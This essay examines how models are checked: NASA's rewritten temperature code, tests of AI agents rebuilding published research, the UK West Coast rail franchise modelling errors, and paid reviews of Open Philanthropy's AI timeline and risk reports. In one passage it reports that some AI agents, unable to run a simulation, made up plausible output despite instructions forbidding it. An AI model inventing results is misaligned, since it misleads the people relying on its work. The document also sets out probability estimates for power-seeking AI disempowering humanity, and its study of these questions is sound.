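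The outsiders who rewrote NASA's temperature-record program in Python aimed to get exactly the same output, so any difference meant a mistake in one of the two programs. Some of the mistakes were NASA's, and the Open Knowledge Foundation reported that NASA's August 2008 update described a bug that the rewrite had uncovered. Barnes and Jones (2011), in *Clear Climate Code*, called the bugs they found and fixed "inconsequential". The temperature record therefore held up under a line-by-line check. According to NASA GISS's *GISS Surface Temperature Analysis*, the institute's present program is an updated version of the outsiders' Python code.

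The rewrite, like the translations of World3, tested only the programming. An anonymous commenter on the blog BigCityLib (2010), who claimed to belong to the project, conceded that identical output "validates only the translation". Testing NASA's choices, such as its adjustment for the warmth of cities, requires a different method, such as the one Berkeley Earth later used for its own temperature record.

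Readable code makes further tests easier. The Python version needed only minor changes to run on a much larger set of weather records (Jones, 2014, *ccc-gistemp and ISTI*).

### AI agents as rebuilders

Knight and Leveson's students each spent about 48 hours on average reading, programming and testing. AI agents can attempt larger tasks in an afternoon. PaperBench (2025), an early test of this ability, gave agents 20 machine-learning papers to replicate without the authors' code and graded the replications using checklists written with the authors' help.

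Four tests from 2026 cover more fields. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social-science papers, but hid the results because agents in early trials often copied them. Salunkhe and colleagues sorted 100 machine-learning papers by what their authors had released. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used 30 physics papers and tested models that are now well behind the best. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used 93 papers whose results came from simulations of antennas, molecules, robots and other systems.

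| Test | What the agents received | Best agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Kohler and colleagues | Data and description of methods | Right sign for 91% of the coefficients it produced, and over 80% within the usual statistical margin |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper, code, data and trained model | 41% of papers reproduced |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper and data, but no code | 15% of papers reproduced |
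| Qiu and colleagues | Paper only | Average score of 34%, no paper fully reproduced |
| Wu and colleagues | Paper, task description and specialist software | Average score of 59%, 13 of 93 papers fully reproduced |

The rows measure different things. Always guessing "positive" would have given the right sign for 68% of Kohler and colleagues' coefficients. Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest models. None of the tests was about forecasting. A short forecasting program such as AI 2027's is probably closer to the social-science analyses, while a program like CovidSim is closer to the simulations.

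The best agent in Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra, took an average of six hours per paper. There were 71 papers that none of the ten set-ups tested could fully reproduce. Experts had reproduced every target before the test, so the low scores reflect the agents' limits more than faults in the papers. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), an agent called Faraday also failed on several papers that the researchers were confident were sound. Modellers therefore have little reason to worry yet if an agent fails to rebuild their forecast.

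Apparent successes also need checking. In Qiu and colleagues' test, some agents that could not get a simulation to work made up plausible output, although the instructions forbade it. Others made mistakes that produced no error message, such as leaving out a step that shifted a laser pulse out of view. Wu and colleagues deleted each agent's output and re-ran its code from scratch before grading. This catches invented files, but it does not catch code that simulates the wrong antenna.

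Agents also tend to stop early. In Salunkhe and colleagues' test, failed attempts used an average of 29% of the computing time allowed. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers.

### Gaps in the description

Kohler and colleagues traced the largest share of mismatches to papers that described their methods incompletely or wrongly. An AI judge assigned the causes, and human checkers confirmed only 33 of the 49 they examined, so the exact shares are uncertain. One clear example is a paper that did not explain how its data coded political parties. One agent guessed that 100 stood for Democrats and another correctly guessed 200, so the second agent's better score was partly luck.

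Even the same agent can fill a gap differently on another attempt. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the task with two agents, 25% to 32% of the paired coefficients differed by more than the usual statistical margin.

On other points, agents are too similar. Qiu and colleagues found that agents often filled gaps with the most common choice in their training data, whether or not it suited the paper. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents from five companies. The agents wrote 23 programs in each of three languages. The table gives Shape of Code's figures for how often two or more programs failed on the same test.

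| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal (2026) | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python (2026) | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust (2026) | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs had fewer shared failures than the students' programs, but their shared failures in Pascal and Rust were still about 70 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently. The nearly equal totals suggest that programs in all three languages may have failed on many of the same inputs. Ten matching rebuilds by agents therefore deserve much less confidence than ten independent checks would, even if the agents come from different companies.

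### What cheap rebuilding changes

Modellers can now test a write-up before they publish it, which may be the most useful change. They could give it to several agents, without the code or the results, and look at where the rebuilt models disagree. *ODD+LLM* (2026) applies this idea to simulations in which AI models play the people, by measuring the range of outcomes that fit a single description. A wide range means that the description leaves out something important. The AI 2027 supplement would have been a good candidate for this test because it was missing its speed-up formula.

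This would not have tested the judgement calls that the supplement did state, such as the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. An agent that follows the description more closely also copies those judgement calls more faithfully.

A reviewer can instead ask agents to depart from the description. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports a trial in which agents first reproduced the main results of ten management studies, then varied the analysts' choices to see whether the findings held. The trial cost $28 to $96 per study, with a median of $56 and about three hours of work. At that price, a funder could order such a check for every forecast it relies on. For one study, the agents' supervisors also rebuilt the outcome from public records, which let them question how the original analysts had selected their sample.

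Someone still has to decide which alternatives are reasonable, and Borjas and Breznau and their critics could not agree on that. *When AI Analysts Disagree* warns against treating the results as automated verdicts, since agents make mistakes and a finding can be sensitive to a choice that was right. Agents also prefer common choices, so if a whole field has settled on a convenient assumption, an agent trained on that field's papers may not test alternatives to it.

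## The West Coast rail franchise failure and government model checks

Outsiders cannot rebuild or re-run a model that its makers do not share. In 2012 the UK's Department for Transport used such a model while choosing a company to run trains on the West Coast main line, between London and Glasgow. In August it announced that First Group had won. Seven weeks later it cancelled the competition because it had found errors in how it calculated the financial security that bidders had to provide. The government then surveyed the checks on all its important models and recommended that each model have a named senior official responsible for it.

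Two official accounts appeared that December. Sam Laidlaw, chief executive of the energy company Centrica, led the Laidlaw Inquiry (2012) at the transport secretary's request. He also sat on the department's board, so the inquiry was not fully independent. The National Audit Office, which works for Parliament and is independent of government, used much of the same evidence in *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012).

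### The competition and the loan

Train companies bid for the line by promising yearly payments to the government, called premiums. The new franchise would last 13 years and 4 months. First's premiums were worth £5.5 billion in present value, £600 million more than those of Virgin, which had run the line since 1997.

A company could win the franchise by promising large premiums in the later years, based on optimistic passenger forecasts. It could then take its profits in the early years and default if the passengers failed to appear. The train company is usually a separate firm with little money of its own, so its parent group would lose little. The department therefore reserved the right to demand a subordinated loan facility. This is money that the parent group commits in advance, which the train company can draw on to cover losses and keep paying its premiums.

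The loan mattered more than in earlier competitions. The department had previously marked down any forecasts it found unrealistic before ranking the bids. This time it ranked bids by the premiums they promised, and used the marked-down forecasts only to test whether a bidder might go bust and how large a loan it needed. An optimistic bidder could win on its own figures, and would lose little money through its optimism if the loan was too small.

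### A model built for something else

The department had no method for sizing the loan when it invited bids in January 2012, and no time to develop one. It decided to use its GDP Resilience Model, which analysts had built to test a new scheme that would compensate train companies if the economy grew much less than forecast. The model simulates a franchise under 500 possible paths of economic growth and counts how often the company defaults. Officials planned to increase the loan until the company defaulted in no more than 22 of the 500 paths (4.4%).

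Bidders never received the model. They got a one-page "ready reckoner" based on its results. For a bidder with a 5% profit margin whose markdown was spread evenly over the franchise, the rule was

loan = 0.6 × (markdown − £160 million)

A markdown of £400 million would mean a loan of £144 million. But bidders could not predict the markdown, so they could not work out the size of their loans.

Officials knew that keeping the model secret invited a legal challenge, but they also feared a challenge if they released it, because they had built it only for internal use. In its note of a call in March 2012, Virgin interpreted the project leader's remarks as effectively an admission that the model was "very basic and would be open to challenge". A paper to the programme board that month also acknowledged that there had been too little time to develop a tool the department could share. The board accepted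 the risk and kept the model private.

### Reading 2010 pounds as future pounds

The inflation error had four steps:

1. Officials entered each bidder's future revenues and costs in nominal terms, meaning the actual sums that would change hands, inflation included.
2. The program removed the inflation, which turned everything into real terms, at 2010 prices.
3. It ran the 500 scenarios and calculated the loan, still at 2010 prices.
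4. Nobody converted the answer back, and officials read it as nominal.

Suppose that a company would need £100 million in 2024, measured at 2010 prices. With inflation of 3% a year, the sum it would actually need is

£100 million × 1.03^14 ≈ £151 million

A loan of £100 million would leave it a third short.

The Laidlaw Inquiry put the understatement at nearly 50%, probably meaning that the correct loans were about 50% larger than those calculated. A literal reading would make them almost twice as large, but at 3% inflation prices take more than 23 years to double. The National Audit Office gave a smaller figure for First, whose calculated loan of £252 million should have been about £355 million, or 41% more. This comparison is approximate because the £252 million came from the ready reckoner and the £355 million from the full model.

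The missing conversion probably did no harm in the model's original use, which was to estimate default rates. A default rate is a percentage, and it is the same in real or nominal terms as long as the analyst uses one of them throughout. The omission became an error when officials used the model to calculate a sum in pounds. This illustrates Sargent's point that a model can be valid for one use and invalid for another. Re-running the program would not have revealed the error, because the result would again have been in 2010 prices.

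### Two values for the same relationship

The other large fault concerned elasticity, which describes how strongly rail revenue responds to the economy. In the model,

revenue relative to forecast = (GDP relative to forecast)^elasticity

If GDP is 10% below forecast, an elasticity of 1.4 puts revenue at 0.9^1.4 times its forecast, or about 14% below. With an elasticity of 1.8, revenue is about 17% below.

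The department used 1.4 in the model and 1.8 when it marked down the bids. Both values had support in the rail industry's forecasting handbook. The edition that was official guidance during the competition gave 1.8, and a newer edition, which the department adopted in August 2012, gave 1.4. Choosing between them was a matter of judgement, but it was inconsistent to use both in the same calculation.

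With an elasticity of 1.8 in the model, some loans would have been two to three times the amounts the department requested. Ernst & Young, which tested the model for the inquiry, estimated that with the loans actually requested, an elasticity of 1.8 could produce defaults in about 30% of scenarios, or 150 out of 500 instead of the intended 22.

An internal paper, apparently from January 2012, acknowledged that a higher elasticity would require loans "unlikely to be deliverable by bidders". The lower figure kept the loans affordable and allowed the competition to continue, which could suggest a motivated choice but doesn't prove one. A senior committee had already approved 1.4 in December 2011, knowing that companies would fail more often if the true value was higher. The newer evidence supported 1.4, which also reduced the risk of overpaying train companies in a recession. Laidlaw attended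 the December meeting, which is a reason to prefer the Audit Office's account of this decision, although his inquiry described the inconsistency bluntly.

### The meeting of 27 June

The department had promised bidders that the model would determine their loans. In the end, officials chose the figures at a meeting.

About a week earlier, officials had told Virgin to expect a loan of about £72 million. Then Atkins, the department's technical adviser, noticed that First had assumed more passengers in the first year than the department had. Atkins thought the evidence supported about two-thirds of the increase. Applying that to every bid reduced Virgin's calculated loan to zero and raised First's to £252 million.

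Fourteen officials attended the meeting that decided how much to ask of each bidder. They settled on £190 million from First, after allowing for £10 million of its own capital, and £40 million from Virgin. Some worried that a higher figure could knock First out of the competition. Others thought it would be odd to demand so much from First and nothing from Virgin when the two bids looked equally risky for the first ten years. Nobody mentioned the guidance that committed the department to using the model. The inquiry interviewed all fourteen but could not establish exactly how they had arrived at the numbers.

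| Fault | Kind | Effect on the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 2010 prices as nominal sums | Slip | Too low, by about £100 million for First |
| Elasticity of 1.4 in the model, 1.8 for the markdowns | Judgement call, applied inconsistently | Too low; 1.8 throughout would have doubled or tripled some |
| Officials' own figures in place of the calculated ones | Breach of the published method | Lower for First, higher for Virgin |
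| Economic forecast a year older than the one in the contract | Slip | Slightly too high |
| Cash reserve rule that did not match the contract | Slip | Too high, probably not by much |

The most important errors made the loans smaller, which suited a department that wanted large premiums and a contract signed on time. But the less important errors made the loans larger, and the inflation error looks like carelessness.

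The department told the inquiry not to ask officials about their "mindset", in case the answers prejudiced separate staff investigations. The inquiry was therefore badly placed to find out whether officials had settled open questions in favour of a result they wanted. Laidlaw thought the restriction had not kept the inquiry from the evidence it needed. He reported no sign of bias against Virgin, but noted that there had been no full search of emails.

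### Reviews that missed the model

The competition went through plenty of reviews, but none of them tested the loan calculation.

- In November 2011 a "hostile review" brought in experts to attack the franchise plans. It found many problems, but there is no evidence that it considered the loan.
- Grant Thornton, an accountancy firm, studied how the loans would respond to different assumptions. It warned that if 2% of a bidder's forecast revenue proved undeliverable, the loan might have to rise by at least £296 million. Its instructions were to use the department's model, and the inquiry found little awareness of its report.
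- Internal auditors considered examining the competition while it was running. Managers steered them toward a "lessons learned" exercise after the contract was signed.
- In July 2012 a team from the Major Projects Authority, a government body that reviews large projects, spent three days on the competition and rated it green. The team had not set out to check any modelling, but senior managers took comfort from the rating.

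Officials recalled internal reviews of the model itself, but there is no record of them or of a model audit, in which specialists formally check the calculations. The analysts who built the model apparently thought their job was to supply its output and that somebody else would ask whether it made sense. To save money, the department also had not hired the outside financial advisers it had used on most earlier franchises.

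Senior people asked questions, but they depended for information on the people they were reviewing. On 31 July the committee that had to endorse the award asked for more assurance about how the department had chosen First. Two days later it received a paper stating that the size of the loan had been calculated to keep the chance of default at or below 4.4%. This was untrue, since officials had set the amount themselves. Eversheds, the department's outside law firm, had raised concerns about this with the project's leader and in-house lawyers a month earlier, but nobody passed them on to more senior people.

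### How the errors came out

Virgin had complained repeatedly over the summer. On 10 August it sent the department a report in which Europa Partners, a corporate finance firm, argued that the extra capital requested was very unlikely to make a risky bid safe. A senior official read the report and advised that it raised no significant new issues. On 14 August Richard Branson, Virgin's founder, asked the prime minister for a delay so that someone could audit the decision. The department announced the next morning that First had won.

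Virgin went to court on 28 August, the day before the department was due to sign the contract. To prepare its defence, the department hired the accountants PwC to examine how various factors would have changed the loans. PwC's work revealed the error in the model, and on 3 October the department cancelled the competition.

The errors came out within about five weeks of the legal challenge, after the department's own checks had missed them for seven months. The department's hired accountants found the inflation error once officials had to consider whether their figures would withstand scrutiny by an opponent's lawyers and a judge. Virgin did not find it because it had never seen the model. Any competent accountant with the same access could probably have found the error in the spring, but nobody had a reason to look for it then.

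This episode strongly supports giving critics, and people who expect to face them, access to a model's workings. It is weaker evidence that litigation is a good way to check models in general, because Virgin was rich, had lost a contract worth billions and had a legal right to complain. A faulty model of hospital demand or pension costs may have no such opponent. The lawsuit also did not settle who should have won the franchise, and the inquiry declined to say whether First would have lost without the errors.

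The National Audit Office counted £8.9 million in staff and adviser costs by December 2012: £1.9 million for the competition, £2.7 million for the legal defence and £4.3 million for the reviews that followed. The department expected to pay another £40 million to reimburse bidders, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *NAO calls for lessons to be learnt over West Coast* (2012). In February 2013 the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the cost at £50 million "at the very least", according to the committee's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition* (2013).

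### The Macpherson review

Nick Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior civil servant, led a wider review, published as HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013). It asked departments to list their "business critical" models, meaning those that drive major spending or could cause serious harm if wrong. Departments reported just under 500. The Department for Transport had the largest share, at 16%.

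Every model on the list had at least some testing by its developers or a review by colleagues. About a third had a model audit. Outsiders could scrutinise the outputs of about half the models, but only a small proportion of those models were themselves public. Scientific models received the most outside review.

The review gave no figure for how many models had adequate checks. It warned that its data could not support such a judgement, because a simple model needs less checking than a complex one. Departments supplied the data, which recorded whether a check had taken place but not how good it was. If officials remember correctly, the GDP Resilience Model could have appeared in the survey as a model that colleagues had reviewed.

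Its eight recommendations were:

1. Check every business-critical model in proportion to the risk, and say so openly if time runs out.
2. Put suitably specialist staff in charge of building, using and checking the models.
3. Give each model a single senior owner throughout its life, and summarise the checks whenever its results go to decision-makers.
4. Have the official who answers to Parliament for each department's spending confirm every year that a system of checks is in place.
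5. Plan how to create a culture, staffing and controls that support good checking.
6. Plan how to provide clear guidance and proper records.
7. Set up a group of experts from across government to share good practice.
8. Assess progress after 12 months.

The most important change is the requirement for a senior owner. This person must confirm that the checks were suitable, that users understand the model's main assumptions and limits, and that they are using its output appropriately. Nobody should use the model without the owner's signature, and the owner must confirm all this again before anyone uses the model for a new purpose. The West Coast competition lacked even a clear owner for the whole project between January and March 2012, when officials decided to use the GDP model to set the size of the loans.

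The Treasury matched the level of checking to the stakes. Most models need testing by their developers and a record of versions. Outside audit is for complex models, high-stakes decisions, and teams that may have fallen into groupthink or have started using a model in a new way. The GDP model would have met several of these criteria.

### The Aqua Book and later practice

In 2015 the Treasury turned these ideas into the Aqua Book, a handbook for government analysts. It keeps the principle that checks should be proportionate to risk, and separates three roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis and explains its purpose, an analyst carries it out, and an assurer makes sure it has been properly checked. If someone had held the assurer's role in 2012, the modellers could not have assumed so easily that sense-checking was someone else's job.

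The National Audit Office's *Reform of the rail franchising programme* judged the Department for Transport better placed to get value for money from franchising than in 2012, but warned of delays, rising costs and stretched staff.

Progress on models was less convincing. Oldfield and Haig (2021) argued in *Analytical modelling and UK Government policy* that many of the problems raised by Laidlaw and Macpherson recurred in the COVID-19 modelling of 2020. In *Financial modelling in government* (2022), the National Audit Office still found weaknesses in how departments analysed uncertainty and in how much they published about their models.

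### What a signature can reach

The 2013 rules would probably have caught the inflation error if they had applied a year earlier. They would have required someone to confirm that a model built to count defaults was fit to calculate loans, and a careful check would have included the units of the model's output. Better records would also have shown who decided to use the model, which neither official account could establish.

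The rules would have had less effect on the elasticity. A senior committee had already considered the figure of 1.4 and approved it after hearing what could go wrong. An owner could truthfully have signed that users understood the assumption. A requirement to show results for both values might have made ministers hesitate, since a default rate of 30% is hard to ignore. But the rules let the owner decide how much checking is enough.

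The owner may also want the same answer as the people who build, run or commission the model, since the Treasury expected owners to come from their senior management. A manager who needs a new train operator in place by December has a strong incentive to accept an assumption that keeps bidders in the competition. On a project that a minister favours, the convenient assumption might be high demand or low cost. The yearly statement to Parliament does little to help, because it confirms that a system of checks exists, not that anyone has challenged a particular number.

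Some of the Treasury's other advice could address such assumptions. It wanted analysts to be free to refuse work when they had too little time or data, and to be able to take serious concerns to a senior person. In 2012 officials had felt inhibited from raising problems, partly because some of their seniors seemed unwilling to listen. A formal route for complaints helps only if people can use it without damaging their careers, and Laidlaw thought that better procedures would achieve little without better leadership.

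Publishing a model lets outsiders challenge it even if its owner is reluctant to. In 2010 the energy department released its 2050 Calculator, a model of ways to cut the country's emissions, and all its assumptions. More than 150,000 people used it, and experts around the world checked it for free. Anyone who found an assumption too optimistic could say so and try another. Models used to award contracts are harder to publish, because they can contain commercial secrets and bidders might tailor their offers to a model's weak points. The National Audit Office nevertheless recommended giving suppliers access to the models behind decisions, and noted that regulators routinely debate such calculations with the companies affected.

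## Paid reviews of reports on AI timelines and growth

The Department for Transport withheld its loan model from the companies it affected. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), an American foundation and major funder of AI safety research, was much more open about its forecasts. Between 2020 and 2023 its staff wrote long reports on when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do. The foundation asked outsiders to criticise the reports and published many of their reviews.

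Several of these reviewers rejected the form of the argument, and their own estimates of the risk from AI ranged from almost zero to over 77%. There is little sign that the reviews changed the headline results. The errors that later looked most important were in a few parameters.

### One estimate behind three reports

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, to forecast when human-level AI would arrive, as Scott Alexander recounts in his essay *Biological Anchors*. Her method, which Alexander summarised again in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), was to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system and how fast the industry's supply was growing. For the amount needed, she used biological guides such as the computation that a human brain performs. In simplified form,

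years to wait = log₁₀(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ powers of ten gained per year

The yearly gain includes better algorithms, which get more out of the same computer. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

Her colleague Tom Davidson relied on this work in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He gave a 30% chance that world output per person would grow by more than 30% a year for over a decade, starting before 2100. He first estimated the chance that by 2080 AI would be able to do any job that a top human worker could do remotely:

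0.7 × 50% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.15 × 15% = 44%

The 50% was his reading of Cotra's framework, the 45% came from a survey of experts, and the 15% from an earlier report of his. He then estimated a 60% chance that such AI would cause explosive growth. Using Cotra's high estimate of 90% instead of 50% would have raised his final figure to about 44%.

Joe Carlsmith, another colleague, wrote a 2021 report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. One of his reviewers, Ben Garfinkel, said in summary that expert opinion and the work of Cotra and Davidson supported the report's timing. An error in Cotra's estimate could therefore affect all three reports, and an economist Davidson had asked about growth was unlikely to catch it.

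### How the reviews worked

Open Philanthropy sought out the reviewers itself. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked Carlsmith's reviewers to read the draft, answer a list of questions and give rough probabilities. They could email or call Carlsmith while reading. He would see their answers by default, but they could send private comments to the colleague running the review. The instructions did not mention a fee.

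The foundation published a review only if the reviewer agreed. Twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report are public, two of them anonymously, but an academic economist who works on AI declined to publish theirs. In the growth report's acknowledgements, Open Philanthropy thanked four economists for comments and six other people for reviewing drafts in depth. Coefficient Giving says the report changed significantly after some of the reviews. Readers without the earlier drafts can't easily tell which criticisms led to changes.

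A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) recalled that such reports usually took over a year, including a long final round of expert review. Each reviewer spent much less time, and one of Davidson's reviewers reported spending about seven hours on the report, some background reading and the reply. Seven hours is enough to judge an argument but leaves little time to test the code, which Davidson had also published.

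### Objections to the form of a forecast

Davidson's earlier report estimated the chance of human-level AI mainly from how long researchers had tried without success. The economist Robin Hanson began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them through the text. He also thought such a simple model could estimate a median date reasonably well but was much less reliable for early dates, which were the report's main output.

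Forecasts for early dates are more sensitive to the assumed shape of the distribution. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI after a median wait of 50 years. One assumes the same chance of success every year, which gives a 13% chance of AI within the first 10 years. The other assumes a bell curve centered on year 50 with a standard deviation of 20 years, which gives about 2%. Their probabilities for the first 10 years, the period that matters for planning now, differ roughly sixfold.

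Two other reviews of that report also criticized its form. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Strasser objected that a final figure of 7.3% was too precise for such vague inputs. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, was uncomfortable using a single probability measure at all, but he also called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen.

Benjamin Jones, an economist who studies AI and growth, challenged an argument in the 2021 report. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, had some precedent. Jones replied that the ratio depends heavily on the ancient growth rate, which nobody knows well. If growth was once 0.03%, the same argument would make 300% growth plausible. The historical record clearly includes a rise of about 3 percentage points, but nothing close to the 27 points needed to go from 3% to 30%.

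Davidson agreed that he should rely less on the ratio. But he argued that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth on the same grounds and would have been wrong. He also suggested counting only growth rates that had lasted for several doublings of the economy, which would rule out arbitrarily low starting figures. His reply is a good reason not to dismiss 30% growth without further consideration, though it does little to show how likely such growth is.

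The choice between ratios and differences also matters in one of Davidson's own models. Each time the world economy doubles, the model multiplies the growth rate by a factor drawn from history, where the growth rate rose by about 40% per doubling on average. If growth starts at 3% and rises by 40% at each doubling, it reaches 30% after about 75 years. The first such increase is 1.2 percentage points. If each later doubling also added 1.2 points, reaching 30% would take about 150 years.

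Davidson disclosed in a footnote that measuring change by differences instead of a ratio would have put explosive growth much later. He justified the ratio by analogy with a model by David Roodman, one of the report's in-depth reviewers. Davidson's version was more cautious than Roodman's, with a median date of 2093 instead of 2043. The choice of ratio is a judgement call, and Jones had found the weak point in Davidson's reasoning for it.

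### Bottlenecks and a test by the modellers

Jones mainly argued that AI could transform many tasks while bottlenecks in the remaining ones hold back growth. As people get better at producing something, its price falls and it becomes a smaller part of the economy. One farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of output to a couple of percent. Bottlenecks also limit the gains from automation. For example, self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them does not make a journey faster.

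Davidson answered that if everyone alive consumed $1 million worth of goods and services a year, average output per person would rise a hundredfold, which takes about 18 years at 30% growth. He thought this would need little new infrastructure. That seems optimistic, because rich people spend money on large houses and other people's time, and the economy would have to supply both to billions of people. His stronger example was expert advice, which AI could provide in almost unlimited quantities.

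In 2021, Jones also doubted that machine learning was close to taking over general cognitive work. That doubt looks much less justified now, but the bottleneck argument does not depend on it.

Epoch AI, a research group, later tested its own growth model, GATE, against similar objections. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, it added three complications, including the assumption that workers who lose tasks to automation never move to other tasks. Even with all three, the model predicted explosive growth around the point where AI can do every economically valuable task. With 40% of tasks automated, it predicted growth of 12% a year.

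This is useful evidence that the result holds under some pessimistic assumptions. However, Epoch chose the complications itself, and Jones doubted that AI would ever reach full automation. GATE's result at 40% is more relevant to Jones's doubt, and it is well below 30%.

### Six premises and twelve reviewers

Carlsmith divided his argument into six premises and asked reviewers for the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

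1. Timelines: by 2070, people will be able to build capable AI systems that plan and understand how to gain power.
2. Incentives: there will be strong reasons to build and use them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but look attractive to use.
4. High-impact failures: some of these systems will cause over a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power.
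5. Disempowerment: this will permanently disempower almost all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of five reviewers and with the later median estimates of a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records).

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
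|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
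| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Seven of the 12 public reviewers gave a lower overall probability than Carlsmith, and five gave a higher one. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to over 77%, from Nate Soares, who runs an AI safety institute.

Garfinkel's and Soares's estimates differed from Carlsmith's more than their written comments suggest. Garfinkel called the report "very reasonable and balanced" and described himself as somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith, but his estimate was less than a tenth of Carlsmith's. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called the report clear and well-reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but his own estimate was over 15 times as high.

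The reviewers' estimates for each premise are also more informative than their overall figures. Wallace, a philosopher, and the anonymous engineer both gave an overall figure of 2%. Wallace thought the AI systems probably wouldn't exist by 2070, but would very likely cause major damage if people deployed them unaligned. The engineer expected the systems to arrive but thought people would catch most problems before they became serious. News of rapid AI progress should therefore raise Wallace's overall figure a great deal and the engineer's very little.

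Readers still need the comments to understand what the numbers mean. Garfinkel found it hard to assign a probability because he was unsure which futures counted as disempowerment. Two people could give the same probability while counting different futures as disempowerment.

### Whether six steps make the risk look small

Some reviewers thought the six-step structure biased the answer. A forecaster who gives each premise a 90% chance ends up with only 53% overall. Soares argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to go right. If survival depends on six safeguards all holding, and each has a 90% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

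Lifland made a similar criticism. He thought the report should ask what it would take to reach a safe future, because asking only how to avoid a disaster would lead Carlsmith and his readers to underestimate the risk.

Multiplying probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, but people may do this poorly or avoid extreme figures. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, yet his overall estimate was 65%. The gap suggests that his separate answers did not fully capture his view, though it does not show which figure was better.

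The questionnaire probably steered reviewers toward Carlsmith's framework by asking for a probability for each premise. Soares gave 85% for the first premise but conditioned his later estimates on fewer premises than the form specified. His objection to the framework's structure is public, but anyone who sees only a table of probabilities would miss it.

### The superforecasters' estimates

Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) describes a second review, by 21 superforecasters. The company Good Judgment ran the review and collected their answers. The FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project, and Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, took over the funding when FTX collapsed.

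The superforecasters first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others added forecasts. They made their final updates in May 2023. Their questionnaire was much like the earlier one, with an added question about whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a different answer from estimating the whole risk directly.

They thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build dangerous systems, but much less likely that those systems would escape control. If Carlsmith's figures for high-impact failures and disempowerment replaced theirs, the product of their medians would rise from 0.2% to about 4%. Changing only their answer to the last premise, which Carlsmith considered largely a question of ethics, would raise it to 0.5%. They and Carlsmith therefore disagree mostly about whether people would notice and stop a dangerous system in time.

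Multiplying the group's medians for the individual questions gives 0.2%, but its median for the whole risk was 1%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. Still, the fivefold gap is a reason not to rely much on the exact figure. On separate questions, the group put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 at 40%. If AGI arrived by then, the group put the chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6%.

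Carlsmith said he had moved only somewhat toward their view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on long-range questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. The last reason is sound if he really had allowed for this, but he acknowledged that he had not written down a forecast of their answers beforehand. He had earlier moved in the opposite direction, raising his estimate from about 5% to over 10% a year after writing his report, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report.

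Carlsmith also made small changes to the public spreadsheet of individual forecasts, after discussing them with Good Judgment. One superforecaster had given two forecasts based on two definitions, and Carlsmith averaged them. He disclosed the changes, and the headline medians came from the separate final round. But it would have been better if someone other than the report's author had made the changes.

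### Parameters that proved badly wrong

In a 2026 retrospective, also released through the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), Alexander concluded that most of Cotra's premises had held up well but that her forecast date was about twenty years too late. By 2022, Cotra had already moved her forecast to 2040.

One likely cause was her estimate of how quickly algorithms improve. The only study available when she wrote gave a rate that now looks much too slow, and she chose an even slower one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computation available must grow by 12 powers of ten, and that cheaper chips and higher spending together supply a quarter of a power of ten each year. The wait is then 34 years if better algorithms halve the computation needed every three years, but 22 years if they halve it every year.

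A reviewer who checked her figure against the published research would have found only one study. A more useful check would have been to test how far the forecast date moved if that study was wrong. The error also made AI look further away, which counts against the suspicion that an AI safety funder had exaggerated the urgency.

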